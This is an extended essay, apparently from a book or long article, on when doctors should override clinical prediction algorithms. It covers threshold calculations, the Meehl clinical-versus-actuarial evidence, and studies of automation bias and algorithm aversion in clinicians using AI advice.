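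Occasionally a finding deserves more weight than its published likelihood ratio implies. Suppose the model gives another patient a 40% risk of sepsis, mainly because of a high lactate and a fast pulse, and the doctor learns that he had a seizure half an hour ago. A seizure temporarily raises both lactate and pulse, so it could explain the high score without sepsis, even though seizures are hardly evidence against sepsis in general. If, among patients with such scores, 30% of those without sepsis and only 2% of those with it had just had a seizure, the likelihood ratio is 0.07 and the risk falls to 4.3%. This is close to a broken-leg case, in which a rare and decisive fact that the rule leaves out makes its prediction wrong.

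### When the numbers are missing or wrong

No one has published a likelihood ratio for a patient asking for more toast. The doctor can often manage without one, because she needs to know only whether the ratio is above or below 0.61. To estimate it, she might picture 100 patients with scores like this man's who have sepsis and 100 who don't, and ask how many in each group would have finished breakfast. If she thinks the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.5, the risk is between 1.7% and 4.2%, and the decision is the same across that range. If she thinks it could be as high as 0.9, the risk could still be 7.3%, and she doesn't know enough to override the algorithm on this evidence alone.

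Such guesses can be badly wrong even for common tests. In Morgan, Pineles and colleagues' *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), practitioners estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and the researchers calculated the likelihood ratio that the change implied.

| Test result | Median ratio implied by practitioners | Ratio from research |
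|---|---|---|
| Positive urine culture, urinary infection | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Positive chest X-ray, pneumonia | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Positive exercise stress test, reduced blood flow to the heart | 21.0 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Negative mammogram, breast cancer | 1.0 | 0.05–0.24 |

The typical practitioner treated a positive stress test as roughly eight to ten times stronger evidence than it is. A likelihood ratio of 1.0 for a negative mammogram means that the result did not lower their estimate of the chance of cancer at all. If doctors misjudge tests as familiar as these, a likelihood ratio that a doctor estimates on the spot needs a wide margin of error.

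The model's predicted risk may also be wrong. If 16% of patients with a predicted risk of 8% really have sepsis, the breakfast finding lowers the man's risk only to 5.4%, and he should have antibiotics. Bedside evidence doesn't correct this kind of error, because the update multiplies whatever odds it starts from. Nieboer and colleagues saw the same problem with the prostate calculator, whose risks were too extreme even before they added the new marker. Its calibration slope was 0.77 (1 is ideal; below 1, high risks are too high and low ones too low). Adding the marker through conditional likelihood ratios ranked patients better but worsened the slope to 0.61. Recalibrating the calculator while adding the marker gave an average slope of 0.96, though it varied a lot between hospitals. A doctor whose hospital has not checked calibration should treat the 8% as a rough figure and override only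 when the finding is strong enough that the decision would still be right if the predicted risk were somewhat off.

An impression such as "he looks well" can be good evidence, since an experienced doctor takes in skin colour, breathing and alertness without listing them. But wishful thinking and overlap with the model's inputs are hardest to detect in impressions. It helps if the doctor breaks the impression into observations she could write down, then strikes out any that are already among the model's inputs.

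How accurately a clinician judges her own reliability also matters. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Among those of similar accuracy, radiologists whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy improved more with AI. This association doesn't show that training people to judge their own accuracy better would have the same effect.

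A stated probability may also reflect fear of missing the disease. Nixon and colleagues re-examined the survey by Morgan and colleagues, in which 553 practitioners gave estimates well above what the evidence supports. They suggest that practitioners who were asked how probable a disease was may have answered how ready they were to act on it. To explain the inflated answers, missing a case would have to be about 16 to 21 times as bad as over-treating, a ratio that is plausible for pneumonia, breast cancer and heart disease. The idea is untested, and the calculation assumes that the practitioners privately had the right probabilities. But such an error would matter for overrides. A doctor who says 20% because missing sepsis would be dreadful, and then compares that figure with a threshold of 5%, has counted the danger twice, because the threshold was already set low to account for it.

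### When another test is the better choice

Before following or overriding the recommendation, the doctor should often order another test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaced the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, the disease is too improbable to be worth a test. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so probable that she should treat without waiting for one. Between the two, she should test and base her decision on the result.

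Suppose a quick blood test for sepsis has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and the model has not used its result. Among 1,000 patients with a 2.5% risk, the same as the man after his breakfast, 25 have sepsis and 975 do not. The units are the same as before.

| Choice | Patients with sepsis treated | Patients treated needlessly | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow: treat everyone | 25 | 975 | −500 |
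| Override: treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, and treat positives | 20 | 195 | +185 |

Testing is the best option before its own burden is counted. A positive result would raise the man's risk to 9.3% and he would get antibiotics, while a negative one would lower it to 0.6%. The advantage of 185 units per 1,000 patients is 0.185 of a unit per patient, so the test is worth doing if its burden (the needle, the money, the nurse's time) is less than about a fifth of the harm of a needless course of antibiotics. If the burden is greater, she should override the algorithm without testing.

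The same test would not help the patient with a 40% risk. A negative result would lower his risk only to 14%, still far above the 5% threshold, so he would get antibiotics whatever the result, and waiting for it would only delay them. If the test were free and immediate, it would be worth doing for risks between about 1.3% and 17%. Costs and delays narrow that range from both ends.

Waiting an hour for a test result does no harm to the man at 2.5%, because he would not be given antibiotics without the test. A patient at 12% would otherwise be treated immediately, so the wait may hurt her if she has sepsis. Her doctor can sometimes avoid this delay by taking blood, starting antibiotics, and stopping them if the results show no sign of sepsis.

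Most test results are a matter of degree. A lactate slightly above normal is very different evidence from one four times normal. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that threshold models that reduce such results to yes or no recommend testing too rarely. The best cut-off for calling a result positive depends on how probable the disease was before the test, so a fixed cut-off loses some of the test's information. The limits of 1.3% and 17% therefore probably understate the range of patients for whom a graded test would be useful.

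### How the patient's own view moves the threshold

Another woman has the same 8% score, but antibiotics once gave her a month of severe diarrhoea, and she regards a needless course as twice as bad as the hospital assumed. H, the harm of needless treatment, is therefore 2 units instead of 1, and the threshold becomes 2/(2 + 19), or 9.5%. Her 8% risk no longer justifies treatment. If her history also makes another bout of diarrhoea more likely, H rises further because the expected harm is greater, regardless of her preferences. Neither her dislike of the drugs nor her bad experience with them is evidence about whether she has sepsis, so her doctor should leave the 8% unchanged and say openly that the threshold has changed.

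The man with the knee replacement might instead want antibiotics. If his brother died of sepsis and he considers a missed case three times as bad as the hospital does, B is 57 units and his threshold is 1.7%. His 2.5% risk is then high enough to treat, even though the doctor was right to lower her estimate. But his antibiotics would also breed resistance that harms other people, and the formula doesn't settle the ethical question of whether she must still prescribe them.

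Djulbegovic and colleagues show how wide the range can be, using real data on rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in people who have already had one clot and finished their first months of treatment. In the trial, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%.

The formula changes slightly for preventive treatment. These patients are all known to be prone to clots, so the threshold is the risk of another clot at which an 81% reduction in that risk equals the harm from bleeding. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the threshold is 4.8%/0.81, or 5.9%. The ordinary formula for an uncertain diagnosis would give 83%, which no guideline recommends, so a doctor needs to know whether a score estimates the probability of a present disease or a future event before she compares it with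 a threshold.

Djulbegovic and colleagues include preferences by multiplying the harm by how bad a bleed seems to the patient relative to a clot. Most patients in the studies they cite rated a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which gives a threshold of 4.4%. Some would have accepted 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. Two people with the same 3% risk of another clot could therefore agree that the score is accurate and reasonably make opposite choices about the drug.

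## When clinicians' exceptions improve on the rule

One patient's recovery is weak evidence that his doctor was right to override the algorithm, because any exception, sound or not, can end well or badly. Comparing the results of many exceptions with what the rule would have produced is more informative. Researchers have compared experts with simple rules since the 1920s, starting with studies of parole in Illinois, and the experts have mostly matched the rules or done worse.

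### From Meehl to the meta-analysis

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical judgment, a person considers the information and decides. The actuarial method reaches a conclusion by a fixed rule derived from recorded outcomes. Both methods can use any kind of fact, including blood results or a nurse's remark that a patient seems withdrawn, but they combine the facts differently.

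Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a rule. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, once a statistical error in one study is corrected. One study, from 1941, compared predictions of how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale was right for about 81% of them and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Most of the items were clinical judgments, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. These impressions evidently contained useful information, and the scale used it better than the staff did.

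In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust summarised the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, an article in *Science*. Their best-known example is the Goldberg Rule, which distinguishes psychosis from neurosis by adding three scores from a personality questionnaire, subtracting two others and comparing the total with a cut-off. The rule was right in 70% of cases, compared with 62% for the average judge and 67% for the best judge. Experts who were later given the rule and could use it as they liked still did worse than the rule alone.

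Leli and Filskov found much the same with a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. The rule was right in 83% of new cases. Without it, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% of cases and experienced ones in 58%. When they saw the rule's result, inexperienced clinicians were right in 68% and experienced ones in 75%, so both groups would still have been more accurate if they had always followed the rule.

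Grove and colleagues' (2000) meta-analysis covered 136 studies in medicine, mental health, education, criminal justice and other fields. Counting a gap of about 60% correct against 50% as clear, the rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the eight exceptions, hoping to find a field where clinicians excel, but found none. Clinicians' experience also made little difference. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective with the same title as Meehl's book, argues that his early conclusion has held up extremely well.

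Grove and Meehl count the 64 ties in the rule's favour because a rule is cheaper than a case conference. That is reasonable for a parole board that could stop holding interviews, but the difference in cost matters less on a ward, where a doctor will see the patient anyway.

### Why extra information often failed to close the gap

The 1989 article reports that clinicians were often less accurate than the rule even when they had more information, and the meta-analysis supports this finding. In most of the studies it covered, clinicians had all the information the rule used and more. The rule did not have more information than the clinicians in any study.

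In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading an eight-page personal form and several further test results. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. The pathologists rated nine features of each slide, then its overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings predicted survival modestly well. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, also found in their own experiment that people's overall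 predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments. They conclude that clinicians supply information no table of frequencies can replace, but that a rule should still combine it.

Some of the exceptions also came from medicine. In a 1989 study, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a severity score for intensive care. The examination may well have given the doctor useful facts that the score lacked. But Dawes and colleagues report in a footnote that the next version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than clinical judgment did.

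### Broken-leg cases

Meehl described a clear case for making an exception. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but this one is reason enough to reject its prediction.

Exceptions can be common even when each kind is rare. If 50 different facts could each overturn a prediction, and each occurs independently in one patient in 500, about one patient in ten has at least one of them. So a doctor who never made exceptions would be wrong about a fair number of patients.

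Grove and Meehl accept all this but think that clinicians mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg cases. In the cinema example, anyone can verify the cast, and everyone agrees that a person in a hip cast won't go to the cinema. Most clinical exceptions lack at least one of these certainties. Overriding a reminder to book cervical screening for a woman whose cervix was surgically removed comes close to having both, since the operation is on record and its consequence is undisputed. An impression such as "He seems a bit brighter today" is hard to verify, and clinicians may not agree on what it implies. The 74-year-old woman's home blood-pressure readings fall in between, because doctors broadly agree that normal readings at home matter, but nobody has checked her cuff.

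The 1989 article names three circumstances in which a clinician might beat the rule.

A clinician can improve on the rule in three situations. The first is when she can reason from a theory. If a patient takes a drug that suppresses fever, his doctor knows that a normal temperature doesn't rule out infection, even if the model's data included hardly anyone on that drug. The second is when she knows a rare fact that decides the case. The third is when she recognises a complicated pattern, such as a facial expression, that a formula cannot take as an input. This third advantage has shrunk because machine-learning models now read images and free text. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had already warned in 1989 that noticing things and combining them are different skills, and that a rule can use almost any observation once somebody has written it down.

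### Overriding has to be right more than half the time

Suppose a rule answers a yes-or-no question, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A doctor overrides it in 100 of those 1,000 cases. Each override corrects an error if the rule was wrong and creates one if it was right.

| Overrides in which the rule was wrong | Errors corrected | Errors created | Accuracy afterwards |
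|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 30 | 70 | 76% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 70 of 100 | 70 | 30 | 84% |

Suppose a rule is right in 80% of 1,000 cases, and a doctor overrides it in 100 of them. Her overrides improve accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of those 100. If she picked them at random, she would on average correct 20 errors and create 80, lowering accuracy to 74%. Because the odds that the rule is wrong start at 1 to 4, her reason for overriding must be more than four times as common among the cases the rule gets wrong as among those it gets right. For a rule that is right 95% of the time, the reason must be more than 19 times as common, so fewer reasons will justify an override as algorithms improve.

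A clinician who overrides a rule more than twice as often as it errs must introduce more errors than she corrects, because she can't correct more errors than the rule makes. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans with software that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of its positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. If missed clots and false alarms were equally bad, rejecting half could improve on the software only if more than a quarter of its positive findings were false. The rejection rates alone don't establish which radiologists were right.

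The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because the doctor and the rule can both be wrong. If the rule misses the diagnosis in 60 of 100 overrides and the doctor finds it in 30 of those, she has corrected 30 errors and made 40 new ones in the cases where the rule was right.

Grove and Meehl conclude from studies comparing clinicians with rules that clinicians' exceptions tend to be wrong. A clinician and a rule score the same on cases where they agree. If clinicians were usually right in the cases where they disagree with the rule, they would be more accurate overall, but in the studies they are not.

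But the two of them also see a gap in this argument, because many disagreements are not deliberate exceptions. The clinician may have weighed the same facts badly, or differently from last week. Suppose a rule is right in 80% of 1,000 cases, and she disagrees with it in 200. In 40 of these she has spotted a special fact, and she is right in 30. In the other 160 she has weighed the facts inconsistently, and she is right in 50. Her overall accuracy is 76%, below the rule's 80%. If she kept only her 40 deliberate exceptions, it would rise to 82%. If a manager persuaded her to give up those 40 but she kept making the other 160, it would fall to 74%.

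Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. If deliberate exceptions turn out to improve on the rule, they would advise clinicians to usually follow it and to set a high threshold for departing from it. This seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of any override when the clinician can't name the fact that prompted it.

### When one error is worse than the other

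Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed case of sepsis and a needless course of antibiotics. In the earlier sepsis example, a missed case was 19 times as bad as a needless course, and weighting the errors accordingly changes the result completely.

Suppose the rule recommends antibiotics and the doctor withholds them from 100 patients, 70 of whom turn out not to have sepsis. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. But if needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and untreated sepsis as 19, her decisions prevent 70 units of harm and cause 570 (30 × 19).

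In general, let w be the share of overridden cases in which the rule was wrong, and let B and H be the benefit and harm from the treatment-threshold formula. Withholding a recommended treatment helps if:

wH > (1 − w)B

w > B/(B + H)

With B at 19 and H at 1, these overrides improve on the rule only if the rule is wrong in more than 95% of them. Overriding it for the man who ate his whole breakfast meets this standard, because 460 of the 472 patients like him (97.5%) did not have sepsis.

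The required w is much lower when the doctor treats patients whom the rule would leave untreated. She helps as long as w is above the ordinary treatment threshold of 5%. Say she treats 100 of these patients and 30 have sepsis. Accuracy falls to 76%, yet her patients gain 570 units and lose only 70.

The studies that Meehl and his successors collected may be unfair to cautious clinicians, since most measures of accuracy count a false alarm as heavily as a miss. This is only a weak defence of unaided judgment, though, because a hospital can build the same caution into the rule by lowering its alert threshold, which reduces misses, the errors that matter most.

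### Whether doctors know something that newer models lack

Most of the 136 studies are old, and many are about psychology. More recent medical studies have directly examined whether doctors have useful information that a model lacks.

An expert can have information that an algorithm lacks and still predict less accurately. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two factors, only one of which is recorded. The algorithm uses the precise value of the recorded factor. The expert observes both factors but registers only whether each is high or low. Her predictions can easily be less accurate overall, even though they contain information that no algorithm could get from the record.

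Their test for this kind of knowledge pairs patients whose recorded data are nearly identical. If the doctor knows nothing beyond those data, randomly swapping the two decisions within a pair should do no harm on average. A computer makes these swaps thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones. Suppose there are 20 pairs in which the doctor admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed admission. If she chose correctly in 16 pairs, random swaps would do at least as well only about 0.6% of the time.

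Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors' admission decisions contained information about who needed hospital care that a common nine-item risk score did not capture, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Some of this information may have come from other parts of the record, which a larger model could also use. And if admission itself affects who later counts as having needed it, that effect would look like the doctors' knowledge in the test results.

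Clinicians can have useful information and still use it poorly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, including the treating doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The model used only the image. Five senior chest radiologists provided the diagnoses that counted as correct.

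The model was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The model's predictions brought no average gain, although the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. The predictions helped when the model was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the predictions with their own information better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The model dates from 2019, and newer systems can read much of the history it lacked, so the advantage that the history gave radiologists may be smaller today.

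Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) examines decisions about testing for heart attack in emergency departments. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk, then studied the patients whom doctors had tested despite a low prediction or left untested despite a high one. The low-risk patients gained little from their tests, and the untested high-risk patients went on to suffer heart problems and deaths. The doctors seemed to rely on too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, rather than to act on something the model had missed.

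Studies of this type have a well-known weakness, the selective labels problem. Nobody knows what a test would have found in an untested patient, and doctors may have had good reasons for not testing. To address this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts in which staff tested more with shifts in which they tested less, since patients do not choose their shift, and the results supported their conclusion. However, these doctors had not seen the model's predictions, so strictly speaking they weren't overriding them. The study is good evidence that unaided departures from predicted risk were often mistakes, but weaker evidence about a doctor who sees the prediction and has a specific reason to reject it.

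The most encouraging result for doctors comes from a study that did not involve overrides. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined 40,762 differential diagnoses by physicians (lists of the conditions that might explain a case) with those of five language models, across 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone, whether individually or in groups. The physicians and the models tended to make different mistakes, so each could make up for some of the other's.

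A formula merged the lists, as Dana and Thomas recommend. Everyone worked from the same text, so the physicians' contribution did not come from examining the patient. The language models are several generations old, and physicians may have less to add to newer ones.

### What the comparisons assume

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts the evidence but thinks that the terms of comparison favored statistical rules. Meehl's comparisons require a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and they score each method by its average performance. Recht argues that under these conditions a statistical rule wins "almost by definition".

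Suppose eight of 100 patients with identical recorded data have sepsis. Anyone who has only those data must give all 100 the same forecast. If forecasts are scored by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is 8%, the rate in the group, and a clinician with only those data can't improve on it.

This argument is correct, but it proves less than Recht suggests. It shows that a best rule exists in hindsight, not that the crude scales and tallies in Meehl's studies would come close to it. It was a real discovery that they so often did. The proof also holds only if the clinician and the rule have the same data. A doctor who knows which of the 100 patients finished breakfast can split the group in two and beat the 8% forecast. The evidence that clinicians usually fail to use such extra information comes from the studies and could not have been derived from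 a definition.

Recht's first condition matters more in a hospital, where few consultations end in a choice between two answers. A doctor who rejects an antibiotic recommendation might order a test, call a colleague or come back in an hour, and a measure of yes-or-no accuracy doesn't count any of these in her favor. Recht also points out that rules become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay fixed for decades. Dawes and colleagues answer that people can update a rule from its results, whereas clinicians seldom get systematic feedback on their own results, but this advantage depends on somebody updating the rule.

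Recht is less convincing when he complains that, for the person affected, the impact on the individual matters more than the impact on the average. Grove and Meehl had already replied to a similar objection with a thought experiment about Russian roulette. A prisoner must choose between a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded and a revolver with five loaded. Although he is unique and will play only once, he should obviously pick the first. A patient whose doctor overrides a rule is in a similar position, since he can't know in advance whether he is one of the patients she helps or one she harms.

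A harder problem is which group's average to use. A 75-year-old man's chance of dying this year changes when his doctor learns that he has a damaged heart valve, and again when she learns that he walks five miles a day. Each fact puts him in a smaller group that resembles him more closely but has fewer records. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups. No formula determines when to stop adding facts, so even someone who wants to follow the statistics has to use some judgment.

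Clinicians also object that a rule developed elsewhere may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that if a rule beats clinicians by 20% in several places, it would still be ahead after losing 10% in a new one. They are too confident, because the early Epic sepsis model and the care-management algorithm that predicted cost both show that a widely used tool can fail badly at the task its users care about. A hospital can rely on Grove and Meehl's argument only if it has checked the rule on its own patients.

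Finally, a doctor may believe that she is better than the clinicians in the studies. Some doctors are, but Grove and Meehl insist that she needs a track record to claim it. The record also has to be long. If she was right in 60 of 100 overrides, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the record would barely show that she does better than chance.

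## How clinicians respond to wrong and right advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a doctor can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. A record of her overrides, however long, leaves out the mistakes she made by accepting wrong advice.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | She corrects an error or keeps a right answer | She makes an error or keeps one |
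| She rejects it | She usually ends up wrong | She avoids the software's error, though her own answer may be wrong too |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. A single mistake doesn't prove that a doctor has either tendency. For example, a doctor who accepts an algorithm's wrong reading of a scan may have had no evidence against it. If a doctor overrides a sepsis alert and withholds antibiotics because the patient ate his whole breakfast, that is a good reason, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis.

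### Measuring reliance

Researchers can separate these outcomes by recording a doctor's judgment before and after she sees the advice, on cases with a known answer. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 scans. Each is right on 70 scans before seeing the advice, and the software is right on 80.

| First judgment | Advice | Cases | Doctor A right at the end | Doctor B right at the end |
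|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 75 |

Doctor A and Doctor B each disagree with the software in 30 cases and change their minds in 15 of them. But Doctor A accepts right advice in 12 of 20 cases (60%) and resists wrong advice in 7 of 10 (70%), while Doctor B's rates are both 50%, no better than chance. Even Doctor A does slightly worse than the software alone. Researchers need both rates because a doctor could score 100% on the first by always following the software, or on the second by always ignoring it.

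When the judgments are probabilities, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between the doctor's first estimate and the software's that she closes after seeing the advice. If she starts at 20%, the software estimates 60% and she ends at 30%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. The right weight depends on how accurate the software is.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed images of the ear, saw the software's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the software's diagnosis in 395 of those and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33. These counts imply that doctors who started out wrong accepted right advice at least 84% of the time, and that doctors who started out right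 resisted wrong advice about 70% of the time.

Professors rejected the software's diagnosis in about a third of their disagreements with it, and junior residents did so in about a fifth. The professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections and the junior residents in 8 of 48. Neither group met the condition that overrides be right more than half the time, although the professors came closer.

Many treatment decisions have no single right answer. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians given identical information about simulated patients prescribed widely different doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. After seeing an AI's suggestion, they changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Researchers can class some suggestions as unsafe, but if several doses are acceptable, they can't tell from the number of changes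 how many were improvements.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

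| Radiologists | Right ratings with a right suggestion | Right ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists were still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how many of the errors they would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's 12 errors in 40 are far above the rate of systems in clinical use.

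Doctors can also make mistakes when the software raises no alert. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also spent less time looking at these cancers. A record of alerts and responses would not include these misses, because the AI had raised no alert.

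More recent trials have used language models, whose wrong answers come with fluent reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, and those given the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

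The advice in the trial was wrong in half the cases, far more than a hospital should tolerate, so the results don't measure the harm from a good assistant. But rare errors might be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen 200 good answers has little reason to check the next one closely.

This deference may come less from automation than from how doctors treat advice in general when they are unsure. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

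### Learning from patients' results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover an algorithm's errors once they see how their patients fare. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug of unproven effectiveness and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

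The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the experiment with a working drug (105 physicians), 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The researchers took the difference, 50, as the correct rating. In the experiment with a useless drug (118 physicians), 70% recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Working drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
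| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Average rating for these patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for these patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The labels influenced what evidence the physicians collected. With the working drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others, so she could expect to see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The label appeared to predict recovery because she had acted on it. The same could happen on a ward where doctors give more care to the patients an algorithm selects.

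The physicians' ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered, the same proportion as with the drug. Yet the average rating of the drug's effectiveness in this group was 47. The ratings near 70 for the "highly sensitive" group suggest that some physicians reported the share of treated patients who recovered, without comparing them with untreated ones. This ordinary mistake about evidence has little to do with AI, but it doesn't explain the 20-point gap between the two groups' ratings, since treated patients recovered equally often in both.

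Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians how reliable the AI seemed with the working drug. Physicians rated it 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who trusted it more did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

The cases were hypothetical, with no examination or history, and the physicians could only choose whether to treat. They could not draw on any knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible under those conditions. That defends the physicians' early treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results. The experiments also had no group that saw unlabelled patients or labels from a human expert, so they don't establish that AI labels mislead doctors more than other labels would.

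### Rejecting right advice

Psychologists introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015, after experiments in which people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm once they saw it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than they did. Most of the evidence about clinicians shows that they benefit less from good advice than they could, but seldom shows why.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians therefore missed most of the benefit the model could have provided, but they may not have rejected its advice. Some may have asked poor questions and never received the right diagnosis, while others may have seen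 it and kept their first impression. The trial did not measure which happened.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) describes an experiment on choosing antidepressants that shows how the two errors can occur together. Measured against experts' choices, clinicians' average accuracy score was 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. The gain from right advice was not statistically significant, although the low baseline left plenty of room for improvement. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy. A hospital that saw only this reduction might tell clinicians to be more sceptical, and they would then benefit even less from right advice.

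In some studies, advice helps only the doctors with the least expertise. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a list of diagnoses from a language model helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. The specialists may have thought of the diagnoses anyway, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they dislike algorithms.

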